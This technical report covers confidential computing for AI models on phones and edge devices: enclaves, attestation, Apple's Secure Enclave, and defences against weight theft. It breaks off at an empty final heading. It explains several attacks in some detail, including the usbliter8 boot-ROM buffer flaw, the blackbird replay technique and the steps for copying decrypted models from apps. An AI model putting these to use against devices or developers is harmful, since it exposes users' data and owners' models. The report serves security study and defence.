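# Confidential computing for AI models on medical devices, phones and industrial sensors

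## What an enclave protects and what changes when someone holds the device

Confidential computing protects data and code while a processor is working on them. Encryption has long covered data in storage and data crossing a network. A processor has to decrypt data before it can compute with it, though, and at that moment whoever controls the operating system can normally read it. Confidential computing moves the work into an enclave, a hardware-isolated area of a chip whose code and data the main operating system cannot read or change. (The industry's usual term is trusted execution environment, or TEE.)

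Cloud companies use enclaves to shield a customer's work from other customers and from the companies' own administrators. The definition of confidential computing in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers, also covers phones, sensors and other edge devices, which run the model themselves outside a data centre. An enclave on such a device is harder to secure, because the attacker may own the device and have opened its case.

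### Why models run on devices, and what there is to protect

A model that runs on the device doesn't need to send data over the network, so it uses no bandwidth and the user's data stays on the device. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of attacks and defences, adds that regulation in health care and finance often limits the transfer of sensitive data to outside servers. Some devices also have to work offline. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, lists uses in glucose sensors, heartbeat monitors, drones, farm equipment, the energy grid and factory sensors that detect when a component is about to fail.

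The most valuable thing on such a device is usually the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Whoever has them and knows the architecture can run the model anywhere. Tsiatsikas and colleagues point out that an attacker who holds the device, or has privileged access to its software, can copy a complete unprotected model straight from storage. The attacker can also use the weights to craft inputs that fool the model, test them at leisure and then use them against other devices. Oesch and colleagues note that such inputs often work even on different models that do the same task.

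The user's inputs, such as photographs, speech or a heart trace, also need protection. Here the user is the potential victim, and the attacker may be a thief or a malicious app. The last thing to protect is the model's correct operation. Someone who can alter the model, or the steps before and after it, can make a device give wrong answers, perhaps only when a chosen trigger appears. An enclave can guard against this tampering, but a model with perfectly protected weights can still give a wrong answer to an image designed to mislead it.

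Breaking into one phone exposes one person's data, but if every phone carries the same model, it also exposes the weights used on all of them. An attacker who wants the weights therefore has reason to spend far more time and money on a single device than one who wants a person's data.

### One model, from storage to accelerator

In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a system that runs a language model inside an enclave on a mobile-class chip, and they describe it in enough detail to trace the model's weights through it. The system uses TrustZone, which splits an Arm chip into a normal world for the ordinary operating system and apps, and a secure world with its own, much smaller operating system. The largest model they tested, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, takes up about 8 GB.

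The device stores the model in flash, encrypted with a model key. The model key is in the same flash, encrypted with a key that the hardware protects, so someone who copies the flash gets both the model and its key as ciphertext. Only the secure world's operating system can decrypt the model key, and it gives the key only to the program that runs the model.

The ordinary operating system manages the files, so loading begins in the normal world, which reads the encrypted weights from flash into ordinary memory. The secure world then reconfigures a memory controller to block the normal world's access to that memory before decrypting the weights. The decrypted model is then in the device's main memory.

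The model still has to reach the accelerator, the part of the chip built for fast neural-network arithmetic. Many enclave designs leave the accelerator out, which makes them much slower. On this chip, the main processor alone needed 164 seconds to work through a 512-token prompt, and the accelerator does that stage about 12.5 times faster. A small driver in the secure world therefore locks the normal world out of the accelerator's controls, waits for any running job to finish, and then opens the protected memory to the accelerator, which reads the unencrypted weights. After the answer, the system may keep some weights in memory, still unencrypted, so that the next answer starts sooner. It clears any memory it hands back.

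The weights are encrypted in flash but unencrypted in the memory chips, on the wires between memory and processor, and inside the processor and accelerator. TrustZone's controllers restrict which addresses requests from within the chip can reach, but they don't encrypt the memory, so they can't stop someone from reading the memory chips or wires directly. Wang and colleagues therefore exclude physical attacks on memory from their threat model. They point to Arm CCA, a newer architecture that runs whole virtual machines as enclaves, as a future remedy, but no mobile device had such hardware when they wrote.

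### What holds an enclave together

The Confidential Computing Consortium defines an enclave as an environment that provides "a level of assurance" that unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use inside it and cannot add, remove or alter that data or the code running there. Keeping the code secret is optional. On a phone, these protections depend on other mechanisms that start before the enclave does.

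Secure boot is a chain of signature checks that lets only approved software start. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes an example. When the device powers on, the processor runs code from the Boot ROM, read-only memory that Apple writes when it makes the chip. That code contains Apple's public key, which the processor uses to check the bootloader's signature. The bootloader then checks the operating system's kernel before running it. If the bootloader fails its check, the device stops and its owner has to restore it from a computer. The Secure Enclave, Apple's separate security processor, has its own secure boot. Nothing checks the Boot ROM, although every later check depends on it. Nobody can change it after manufacture, so a flaw in it lasts as long as the chip.

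A device-bound key is one that a particular chip holds and never releases to ordinary software. The hardware-protected key in the TrustZone system is an example. In Apple's design for file encryption, the Secure Enclave passes keys to a dedicated encryption engine over a special channel, and the main processor never has access to them. Moving the encrypted file to another device therefore doesn't help a thief, who still has to make the original chip decrypt it or extract the key from that chip.

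### Attestation and key release

Secure boot controls what a device runs, but it gives a model's owner, perhaps on another continent, no evidence of it. Attestation does: it is a report, signed by the hardware, that tells a remote party what software the device is running. The Confidential Computing Consortium sets out a typical exchange between the device and a verifier, the party that judges the evidence:

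1. The verifier opens a secure connection to the device and sends a challenge, an unpredictable number that it has not used before.
2. The device passes the challenge to a trusted hardware component and asks for evidence of its current state.
3. The component collects measurements. A measurement is typically a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the software changes.
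4. The component signs the measurements together with the challenge, using a key that other software on the device cannot reach.
5. The device returns the signed evidence.
6. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the evidence contains its own challenge and so is not an old recording, and compares the measurements with reference values, the known fingerprints of approved software.

If all of this succeeds, the owner can send the model or, if the device already holds an encrypted copy, just the key, which is called key release. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's attestation architecture, lists protecting a machine-learning model as one of its standard uses and counts the customer who bought the device among the possible attackers.

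Attestation mostly covers the state of the software at launch, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) warns that it will not detect a successful attack after launch. The model's owner can refuse to release more keys to a device that turns out to be vulnerable, but cannot recall weights that someone has already extracted.

Attestation also depends entirely on the signing key. An attacker who extracts that key from one chip can sign false evidence on any computer, and the verifier will send the model to a machine with no enclave. In the Internet's reference architecture, Birkholz and colleagues grade the protection of such keys. Isolation by an ordinary operating system gives minimal protection, and an enclave gives moderate protection. For high protection, they call for specialised hardware that resists attackers who open the chip, disrupt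 its power supply or clock, or exploit leakage through its power use and radio emissions.

### Ways into a device that someone holds

Physical attacks on a device fall into six broad classes, which differ a good deal in cost.

- Reading storage means copying the contents of the flash memory, through the device's own software or by removing the memory chip. Encryption with a device-bound key is the usual answer.
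- Debug ports are connections that engineers use during development to stop a processor and inspect its memory. A manufacturer that leaves one open in the finished product leaves the same access to everyone else.
- Bus probing means recording or altering the signals between chips, above all between processor and memory. A small circuit placed in that path for the purpose is an interposer.
- Fault injection, or glitching, disturbs the chip with a voltage drop, an electromagnetic pulse or a laser so that it skips or corrupts an instruction. The instruction might be the one that rejects a bad signature during secure boot.
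- Side channels leak information through power use, electromagnetic emissions or timing, without any access control being broken.
- Opening the chip means removing its packaging and putting probes on the circuits inside.

Side channels can reveal a secret even if the attacker never reads the enclave's memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives a simplified example from elliptic-curve cryptography, in which a program processes a secret number bit by bit. It performs a doubling for each 0, and a doubling followed by an addition for each 1. The two operations draw different amounts of power, so an attacker with a sufficiently precise power trace can work out the number. Performing a dummy addition after the doubling for each 0 removes the difference. Protecting a neural network adds more overhead. Oesch and colleagues cite designs that split every sensitive value into random shares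 so that no single measurement reveals it. These designs increased a combined measure of chip area and delay by a factor of 4.7 to 5.4, which is more than most battery-powered sensors can accommodate.

The same paper sorts attackers into four profiles by the access they have:

- A1 can choose the model's inputs and see its outputs, as any user can.
- A2 controls software outside the enclave: an app, a driver or the whole operating system.
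- A3 has captured a device and can read its storage, use its debug ports, measure its power use or emissions, and attempt limited fault injection.
- A4 has a laboratory and can also open the chip and probe it.

The attacker profiles overlap. CLKSCREW broke TrustZone and Plundervolt broke Intel's SGX enclaves. Both attacks induced faults from software alone, by misusing the processor's power-management controls. Conversely, holding a device does not automatically give an attacker control of its enclave. Oesch and colleagues credit enclave isolation with stopping A2 and only some of A3. For A4 they want a separate physical barrier, with its own justification. They also ask anyone who claims a device is secure to state the attacker's resources: how many measurements, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices. A claim that a device is "secure against physical attack" means little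 without these details, which manufacturers seldom publish.

### What the industry includes and leaves out

The Confidential Computing Consortium's goal is that an attack on a running enclave by the machine's owner or operator should not be "economically or logically viable". It concedes that absolute security does not exist, and that nation states and some academic institutions weigh the costs of an attack differently. The standard is sensible, but whether an enclave meets it depends on the value of what is inside. An attack that takes a skilled person weeks and some expensive equipment is a poor way to get one stranger's photographs, but it could be a cheap way to get a proprietary model, which may cost millions of dollars to develop, according to Wang and colleagues.

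The Consortium includes in its scope software attacks, attacks on the attestation protocol, and attacks on the cryptography. It also includes crude tampering in the supply chain, such as adding a debug port, and "basic" physical attacks: extracting data from chilled memory chips, which hold their contents briefly after the power goes off; monitoring buses and caches; and plugging attack devices into existing ports. It excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks, which typically need long or invasive access to the hardware, as well as tampering with the processor during manufacture and attacks that only stop the machine from working.

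Oesch and colleagues do not place bus probing in any of the Oak Ridge profiles, but it fits A3 because the attacker must have the device but doesn't need to open the chip.

| Attack | Attacker | Consortium's 2022 position |
|---|---|---|
| Reading storage | A3, or A2 through the operating system | Concerns data at rest; may be in scope |
| Debug ports | A3 | In scope if added in the supply chain, or if an attack device goes into an existing port |
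| Bus probing | A3 | In scope, as bus monitoring |
| Fault injection | A3, sometimes A2 | Not on either list |
| Side channels | A3, sometimes A2 | Enclave's secrecy assumes none are exploitable |
| Opening the chip | A4 | Out of scope |

A captured device is weakest against the attacks in the middle of the table. Fault injection doesn't require opening the chip, and the Consortium classes it as neither in scope nor out of scope. The Consortium treats protection against side channels as an assumption, and divides the work of making it true among chipmakers, software suppliers and application developers. Even against attacks clearly marked "in scope", the Consortium says that protection varies with the chip and that vendors may draw the line differently in the grey areas. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so it doesn't protect against someone who reads the bus. Intel's 2025 security announcement,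 *TEE.fail*, keeps interposers out of scope for its server chips.

These gaps matter less in a data centre, where locks, guards and cameras keep most people away from the hardware. The Confidential Computing Consortium now states that confidential computing does not stop all physical attacks and depends on the data centre's physical security. Intel likewise tells those who rely on its enclaves to understand how well the machines are physically protected. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) notes that a server enclave's attestation report authenticates the chip and its software but does not show who operates the machine, so a user cannot tell whether it is in a cloud provider's building or someone's garage.

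Some authorities doubt that enclaves are enough even inside a guarded building. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2025), values confidential computing as an additional layer of defence but judges it not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. Someone holding a phone, a bedside monitor or a factory sensor is in a stronger position than that administrator, because no guard restricts their access and they have as much time as they like. It is therefore unclear how much protection an enclave designed for a guarded building still provides on these devices.

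## Face recognition inside the iPhone's Secure Enclave

Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone when its owner looks at it, runs neural networks under the protection of the Secure Enclave. Apple gives the enclave its own processor and encrypts its working memory, which TrustZone alone does not do. The design protects the user's face data, but this does not establish whether it could also protect a model's weights.

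### From the camera to the match

The Secure Enclave is a small processor that runs its own operating system, sepOS, and sits on the same chip as the iPhone's main processor. According to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*, part of the company's current security guide, no other software runs on this processor. That helps prevent side-channel attacks in which a malicious program shares a core with its target.

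Apple's *Biometric security* and Apple's *Facial matching security* cover the path of a face scan:

1. The camera system finds a face, and Face ID checks that the eyes are open and directed at the phone.
2. The camera projects thousands of infrared dots and reads them to form a depth map, alongside a flat infrared image. It varies the sequence of captures at random and projects a pattern specific to that phone, which makes a faked scan harder to pass off.
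3. The phone digitally signs the images and depth maps and sends them to the Secure Enclave.
4. The Secure Neural Engine, an accelerator under the enclave's control, converts them into a mathematical representation of the face and compares it with the enrolled one. Another network looks for photographs and masks.
5. The enclave decides whether the face matches, and Face ID discards the images.

The Secure Enclave stores representations of the user's face from enrolment and from some later unlocks, encrypted so that only the enclave can read them. They never leave the phone, even in a backup.

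On the A11 to A13 chips, the Secure Neural Engine was part of the Secure Enclave. Since the A14, released in 2020, Apple has used a secure mode of the phone's ordinary neural engine instead. A hardware controller switches the engine between jobs from the main processor and jobs from the enclave. It resets the engine's state at every switch so that apps can't read leftover face data. In secure mode, the engine can access only authorised memory, which is encrypted with a separate key.

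The encryption of the stored face data depends on a device-bound key called the UID. The enclave generates this key at random during manufacture and writes it into fuses on the chip, and Apple keeps no copy. Even sepOS, the enclave's operating system, can't read the key, and software can use it only through the encryption hardware.

### Protecting the enclave's memory

The enclave has only 4,096 bytes of its own memory, according to *Demystifying The Secure Enclave Processor* (Mandt, 2016). It therefore uses a reserved region of the phone's main memory, and an attacker could probe the wires to that memory.

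When the phone starts, the enclave's boot ROM generates a random memory key that lasts until the next restart. Each time the enclave writes a block of data to memory, a hardware unit encrypts the block with the AES cipher and stores it with an authentication tag, a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The hardware checks the tag when the enclave reads the block back, and if the tag is wrong, the enclave stops accepting requests until the phone restarts.

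Tags alone do not stop replay. An attacker with an interposer could record a block and its tag, wait for the enclave to overwrite them, and then restore the old pair. The tag would still be valid, so the enclave would use out-of-date data. From the A11 on, Apple therefore gives each block an anti-replay value, which the hardware updates at every write and includes in the tag's calculation. Because an attacker could restore the old value too, an integrity tree protects these values. Each level of the tree authenticates the level below, and the root is stored in memory inside the enclave, so old data restored to external memory would not match it.

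Every write updates each level of the tree, and every read checks each level, so a larger region, which needs more levels, takes more work per access. Apple says the memory protection has no performance trade-off, which is plausible for a small enclave with occasional work. Apple doesn't give the size of the region or the shape of the tree. If blocks were 64 bytes and each node had eight branches, a 16 MB region would have 262,144 blocks and need six levels. A region of 8 GB, enough for the largest model that Wang and colleagues ran under TrustZone, would have about 134 million blocks and need nine.

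A language model typically reads nearly all its weights for every token, so any extra work per block is repeated across the whole 8 GB, many times in one answer. This repetition is a bigger difficulty than the three extra levels. A designer could avoid some of the work, because weights don't change while the model runs and need less replay protection than changing data. Server chips have far more memory to cover, so they use a deterministic encryption with less overhead, which attackers have exploited with interposers.

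Apple also addresses fault injection and power analysis, attacks that the Confidential Computing Consortium either does not list or assumes will not happen. Monitoring circuits stop the enclave's clocks if the voltage or frequency leaves its safe range, and the encryption hardware has countermeasures against power measurements. Apple does not say how many power measurements or fault injection attempts these defenses can withstand.

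### Protection for the user, not for a model's owner

Apple designed the enclave to keep the user's data secure even if an attacker takes over the main operating system's kernel. The keys to the user's files depend on both the passcode and the UID, so a thief has to guess the passcode on the original phone. In devices first released since autumn 2020, a separate storage chip counts the guesses and erases the protected data when they exceed the limit, which is ten on an iPhone.

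An outside developer can't use the Secure Enclave to hide a model's weights from the phone's owner, because the developer can't add a network to it. The enclave's boot ROM starts only a correctly signed copy of sepOS, the enclave's operating system. Apple's assurances about Face ID concern face data, and Apple doesn't promise to keep the weights of its own Face ID networks secret.

In 2017, hackers decrypted the enclave's firmware but did not get its private keys, and the Apple news site 9to5Mac concluded that users had not been at risk. If the firmware had contained a secret model, the hackers would have obtained it.

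Apple's Secure Enclave guide describes only biometric work for the Secure Neural Engine, which converts images of faces and eyes into mathematical representations. The guide does not mention Apple's general on-device language models, so it provides no evidence that the enclave protects their weights.

If a model is stored as an ordinary file, the phone's storage encryption protects it from someone who removes the flash chip. But someone who controls the main operating system can read the decrypted file and copy the weights, unless the developer has added another defence.

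### Known breaks, by chip generation

Three published exploits attack code that Apple built permanently into its chips and cannot update. Two break the main processor's boot ROM, and one breaks the Secure Enclave's.

The first, checkm8, appeared in 2019 and works on chips up to the A11. The attacker connects the phone to a computer in DFU mode, a low-level mode for reinstalling the phone's software, and can then run any code on the main processor until the next restart. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, noted that the attacker still needs the user's PIN or fingerprint to access data protected by the Secure Enclave.

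*Tethered jailbreaks are back* (Trail of Bits, 2019) reports that Apple's threat model for the enclave included another boot ROM exploit. Someone who controls the boot ROM can "demote" the phone, which switches on its debug port. Demotion also makes the enclave change its UID key, and nobody can then decrypt the data already on the phone. This is a serious obstacle for a thief who wants the photographs, but it matters much less to an owner who wants an app's model weights, because the owner can erase the phone and reinstall the app.

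Researchers then broke the enclave itself in 2020. Xu Hao of Team Pangu, a Chinese research group, presented an unpatchable flaw in Shanghai that July, and an exploit known as blackbird uses a flaw in the enclave's boot ROM. The main processor sets the boundaries of the enclave's memory early in start-up. littlelailo (2020) explains in *Prove that I had blackbird* that the enclave's boot ROM has to check those boundaries, or the main processor could write into the enclave's memory.

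The check was faulty because the enclave ignored the highest bits of the boundary addresses while the memory controller used them, according to The iPhone Wiki's *Blackbird Exploit*. The controller therefore protected one range of memory while the enclave used another. An attacker who had already taken over the main processor, for example with checkm8, could reach the enclave's real memory. Its contents were still encrypted, but these chips had no replay protection, so the attacker could record valid blocks, put them back later and get the enclave to run unsigned code. On the A8 and A9, the attacker could also force the enclave to reuse its memory key after a restart.

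The wiki lists blackbird as working on the A8, A9 and A10, and on the T2 security chip in some Intel-based Macs. None of these chips runs Face ID, which began with the A11. With the A11, Apple also introduced replay protection, which removes the technique that blackbird uses on the A10 and T2. At the time, however, AppleInsider's *Security Enclave vulnerability seems scary, but won't affect most iPhone users* included Face ID records in the data potentially at risk, and 9to5Mac gave the affected range as A7 to A11.

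The most recent exploit, usbliter8, was published in June 2026 by the security company Paradigm Shift, which found it, and breaks the main boot ROM of the A12 and A13. *Introducing usbliter8* (Paradigm Shift, 2026) traces it to the chip's USB controller. The controller stores up to three 8-byte setup packets, then moves its write position back 24 bytes. It also accepts shorter packets, which can take up only 4 bytes each. Three of those move the position forward 12 bytes, but the controller still moves it back 24, leaving it 12 bytes before the start of the buffer. By repeating this, an attacker can overwrite memory further and further back. The A11 is not affected because its software resets the position after every packet. On the A14 and later, the boot ROM appears to restrict which memory the USB controller can reach.

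An ordinary computer can't send such malformed packets, so the attacker needs a small microcontroller board. An attacker who has the board and the phone can run the exploit in less than two seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026). The original version let the attacker demote the phone or start a modified bootloader. Elcomsoft, a maker of forensic tools, extended the exploit on the A12 to read and write memory and to start unsigned software in Apple's normal format (*A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches*, 2026).

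Elcomsoft did not report a break of the enclave. From the A12 on, Apple's boot ROM sets a register before the phone enters DFU mode, and the enclave uses that register to limit access to user data. Because usbliter8 starts from DFU mode, the limit should already be in force when the attack begins.

| Chips | Main boot ROM | Enclave | Relevant protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A8 to A10, T2 | Broken by checkm8 | Broken by blackbird | Memory encryption and tags, no replay protection |
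| A11 | Broken by checkm8 | No known public break | Replay protection added |
| A12 and A13 | Broken by usbliter8 | No known public break | Enclave limits data access in DFU mode; the A13 adds a separate check on the enclave's software |
| A14 and later | No known public break | No known public break | Boot ROM appears to restrict the USB controller's memory access |

Chawake (2026) reported in *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline* that a judge in a trade-secrets case ordered usbliter8 taken offline in late July 2026. Elcomsoft had published its modified version twelve days before the order, and the flaw will remain in the affected chips however the case ends.

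Elcomsoft's tool can also decrypt data with the group key, which all devices with the same chip share. Apple encrypted some older bootloaders this way, and Elcomsoft notes that the keys to those bootloaders are already public. Model weights encrypted under a group key would have the same weakness, because an attacker who compromised one phone could decrypt them for everybody.

### What carries over to other devices

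Other chipmakers could adopt much of the hardware design. A device that runs someone else's model would benefit from a separate security processor, a reset of the accelerator between jobs, and a separate memory key for the accelerator's protected work. Encrypting the memory would protect against bus probing, which TrustZone can't stop.

Face matching is better suited to secure hardware than a general language model is. Apple's principle is to give security hardware "limited and discretely defined functions", and face matching is a short task whose result is little more than a yes or no. A general language model needs gigabytes of protected memory, and its long answers give an attacker much more material for imitating the model.

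Apple also designs the chip, controls the software in the enclave and trains the networks, so it doesn't have to convince another company that a phone is safe before sending the phone a model. An outside developer sending a model would need attestation and key release, as well as a chipmaker willing to let other companies' code into the enclave.

Face data also differs from phone to phone, while a developer usually ships the same model weights to every phone. An attacker who wants the weights can therefore target the weakest chip that the app supports.

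## App models on Android phones, partly or wholly inside an enclave

Outside developers can't put a model into Apple's Secure Enclave. Android phones have TrustZone and, more recently, protected virtual machines, and researchers have used both to run models where the phone's owner can't read them. App developers have rarely adopted these designs, and most of the app models that researchers have examined were easy to copy.

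### How exposed app models are

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun et al., 2020) was the first large study of how apps protect their on-device models. It analysed 46,753 Android apps from Chinese and US app markets and found that 41% of those with on-device machine learning did nothing to protect their models. Sun and colleagues could often recover encrypted models without sophisticated analysis, and some developers shipped the same encrypted model in several apps. *NeuroDeX* (2025), a later paper on reverse-engineering models, reports that they succeeded with 66% of the apps that had some protection. If both percentages refer to the same set of apps, an attacker could extract models from about 80% of them (41%, plus 66% of the remaining 59%).

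*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences for phone models, describes how an attacker can extract a model from an app. The attacker unpacks the app and searches for files with extensions that machine-learning frameworks use, such as .tflite. If the developer encrypted the model, the attacker runs the app, waits until it decrypts the model, and copies it from memory. The attacker does all of this on their own phone. Huang and colleagues consider this more practical than attacks that depend on controlling another user's inputs.

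Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) later automated this work in *DeMistify*, with a tool that finds a model in an app, extracts it and reuses the service around it. *NeuroDeX* reports that the tool ran 82.73% of the models successfully. That figure doesn't show whether the share of unprotected apps has fallen since Sun and colleagues counted them.

Extraction sometimes fails. *THEMIS* (2025), a paper on watermarking phone models, tried the memory method on several real apps with encrypted models and found two causes of failure. Some extracted models lacked the description of their inputs and outputs, which made them unusable as extracted. Other apps used a decryption function that the tool didn't support, so the memory it was monitoring stayed empty. Tracing the app's calls while it runs can supply a missing description. An unfamiliar decryption function means more work for the attacker, but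 the app still has to decrypt the model in memory that the phone's owner can read.

Many developers don't use secure hardware even for small secrets such as cryptographic keys. In *KeyDroid*, Blessing, Anderson and Beresford (2025) examined 490,119 Android apps and found that 56.3% of those that declare they process sensitive user data don't use the phone's trusted hardware. Only 5.03% of the apps that collect sensitive data use the strongest kind, a security chip separate from the main processor. These figures concern keys, not models, and a key held in this hardware would protect an ordinary app's model only in storage.

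Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ASGARD* that running the model in an enclave would have made the memory-copying attacks impossible, but that developers have not adopted the existing designs. They attribute this mainly to the limits of TrustZone. Lack of research isn't the reason. In a review of 71 papers by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, half of the proposed defences address the theft of intellectual property, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers.

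### The space inside TrustZone

A phone's secure world typically has 10 to 32 MB of memory and no access to the accelerator, according to Moon and colleagues. A language model with 3 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per weight, takes up 1.5 GB, about 47 times the upper end of that range. At the same precision, 32 MB could hold 64 million weights, but only if the program and its intermediate results needed no space.

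The manufacturer chooses this limit, and the chip could protect more memory. *FlexServe* (2026), a paper on a system for running language models on phones, explains why manufacturers keep the reservation small. TrustZone can mark only a few regions of memory as secure (eight, for example), and each has to be one unbroken block. Nothing else on the phone can use memory that the manufacturer permanently assigns to the secure world, so reserving 8 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model would badly slow ordinary apps.

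A system can avoid a permanent reservation by making memory secure only while the model needs it, but the two operating systems then have to share the memory. Apps can't use it while the secure world keeps the weights loaded, and if the secure world releases it after every answer, it has to load the model again. In *FlexServe*'s measurements with a 128-token prompt, releasing the memory made the wait for the first token 2.54 times as long.

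App developers also have trouble getting their programs into the secure world. Siby, Abdollahi and colleagues (2024), in *GUARANTEE*, note that TrustZone was mainly for the manufacturer's own services, such as key management. All programs in the secure world rely on the same small operating system, which attackers have compromised many times. Manufacturers therefore restrict and check the programs that outside developers want to run there. A developer whose app runs on phones from several manufacturers might need a separate agreement with each.

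### Hiding the last layers

A neural network consists of layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. If the whole network doesn't fit in the secure world, a developer can put some layers there and leave the rest outside, where they can use the accelerator.

*Towards Characterizing and Limiting Information Exposure in DNN Layers* (2019) moved successive layers of VGG-7, a small image classifier, into TrustZone, working backwards from the final layer. It used a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, with 16 MiB of secure memory, and fine-tuned the model on handwritten digits and on small photographs. *DarkneTZ* (2020), by Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, developed the idea into a system that runs selected layers in TrustZone's secure world.

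Both projects chose the last layers because these leak the most about the training data. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was used to train the model. The attack works better with access to the model's internal values, and hiding the last layers keeps the most useful ones from the attacker.

This protects the people in the training data more than it protects the model's owner. *Amulet* (2025), a later design, points out that the layers outside the enclave have no protection. Someone who wants the weights can copy those layers from the phone and then has to reconstruct only the last few.

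### Sending out the multiplications

Another way to split a network is by type of operation. Nearly all the work is in the linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. Between them are cheap non-linear steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Slalom, an early design for enclaves with an untrusted graphics processor (GPU), keeps the non-linear steps inside and sends the multiplications out. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, summarises the method. Suppose the enclave has an input X and needs Y = XW, where W is the matrix of weights:

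1. In advance, the enclave picks a random matrix R and computes RW.
2. When the input arrives, the enclave sends X + R to the GPU, which can't tell what X was.
3. The GPU multiplies by the weights and returns (X + R)W, which equals XW + RW.
4. The enclave subtracts RW, which leaves XW.
5. The enclave checks that the GPU multiplied correctly.

The enclave uses Freivalds' algorithm to check that Y = XW. It picks a random vector s and compares Ys with X(Ws). The two are equal if Y is correct and almost certainly differ if it is wrong, provided the entries of s come from a large enough range. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices directly takes a billion multiplications, while the check takes about three million because it only multiplies a matrix by a vector three times.

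Slalom hides the user's input but not the weights, which the GPU needs for its multiplications. It therefore suits users who don't trust the machine's operator, but not developers who don't trust the phone's owner. *Amulet* reports that ResNet-18, a common image classifier, takes 14 times as long to run under Slalom as it does unprotected.

*ShadowNet* (2020) is designed to hide the weights. It disguises the linear layers' weights before they leave the secure world, lets the accelerator compute with the disguised version, and corrects the results in the secure world, where the non-linear steps also run. The prototype ran under Android on a HiKey960 development board with TrustZone. Its secure world used OP-TEE, an open-source operating system that usually reserves a small area of memory, such as 32 MB.

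Each time the model moves from a non-linear step to a linear layer, the processor has to switch worlds and ShadowNet has to disguise the data again. Moon and colleagues simulated ShadowNet on MobileNetV1, an image classifier for phones. Judging by their figures, inference took about 4.4 times as long as it did unprotected, but only about 1.5 times as long without the disguise, so most of the delay came from disguising and restoring the data. Moon and colleagues designed a rival system, but their simulation left out the overhead of passing messages between the worlds, which favours ShadowNet.

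### What a public base model gives away

Many developers fine-tune a public model on their own data, which changes the weights but leaves much of the original recognisable. An attacker can therefore often work out which public model a developer started from. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that identified the public models behind Android apps and used them to craft misleading inputs. It succeeded against 38 of 53 apps with fine-tuned models.

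The same knowledge undermines split designs, which run some of a model's layers in an enclave and the rest on an untrusted accelerator. Zhang and colleagues, whose work Siby and colleagues summarise, showed that the split designs they examined were open to attacks on the model's privacy. Against a design like DarkneTZ, an attacker can copy the exposed layers from the phone and fill the gap with the corresponding layers of the public model. They then send inputs to the app, record its answers, and train the combined model until it gives the same answers. The public layers give the attacker a good approximation of the hidden layers, which they would otherwise have to learn from scratch.

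Disguising weights can fail for a similar reason. Huang and colleagues report an attack called ArrowMatch on language models split between an enclave and an accelerator. It treats groups of weights as vectors and compares the directions of the disguised vectors with those in the public model. Shuffling and rescaling the groups, for example, does not change their directions. If fine-tuning has changed the directions only slightly, the attacker can match each disguised vector to its public counterpart and undo the shuffling. ArrowMatch recovered the private weights from lightweight disguises of this general kind.

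TEESlice, by Zhang and colleagues, splits the model before training. The developer uses a public model as the backbone, which runs outside the enclave, and puts everything learned from private data into small added pieces that run inside it. An attacker who copies the backbone gets only a model that is already public. MirrorNet, by Liu and colleagues, also combines a backbone outside the enclave with a lightweight network inside it.

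TEESlice needs a public backbone that is good enough for the task and private pieces small enough for the secure world. An app that recognises plant diseases with a fine-tuned image model can realistically meet both conditions. A company that has trained its own model from scratch has no public backbone to leave outside the enclave, so it would have to publish most of the model or fit all of it inside. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025), in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*, argue from Zhang and colleagues' results that the whole model should run inside the enclave.

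### Small whole models in TrustZone

A small enough model fits in the secure world as it is. *TEE-X* (2026) runs vision models there entirely on the main processor, because using the GPU could expose the weights and intermediate data. To recover some speed, it uses the processor's vector instructions, which perform several multiplications at once. It also lowers its peak use of secure memory with shared memory, which doesn't count against TrustZone's limit.

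Even with a small model, programming for OP-TEE is difficult. It has no standard C library and doesn't let a program run several threads, so developers have to rewrite their software. Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, avoid the rewriting by putting a WebAssembly runtime in the secure world. WebAssembly is a portable program format, and more than seventy languages can be compiled to it. The developer converts the model to C code, compiles it to WebAssembly, then signs and encrypts the result. The decryption key is derived from a second key that the developer burns into the device's fuses and that only the secure world can read. The system works offline, whereas WaTZ, an earlier WebAssembly system, had to contact a remote server before it received its secrets.

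The team tested it on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and machines. MobileNetV2, another image classifier, took 5.6% longer to run in the secure world than with the same runtime under Linux. Moving from ordinary compiled code under Linux to the protected version roughly doubles the time per image, mostly because of the runtime itself. In a set of numerical benchmarks, WebAssembly was 22% slower than code written specifically for OP-TEE. The team couldn't make that comparison for MobileNetV2 because the program written for OP-TEE was 14.9 MiB, which was too large for OP-TEE to load.

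The system can't use the GPU, and its conversion tool supports only about half the operations in ONNX, the model format it starts from. It also needs a key burned into the device's fuses before the device reaches the customer. A company selling its own cameras can do this, but an app developer never handles the customer's phone.

### A whole model in a protected virtual machine

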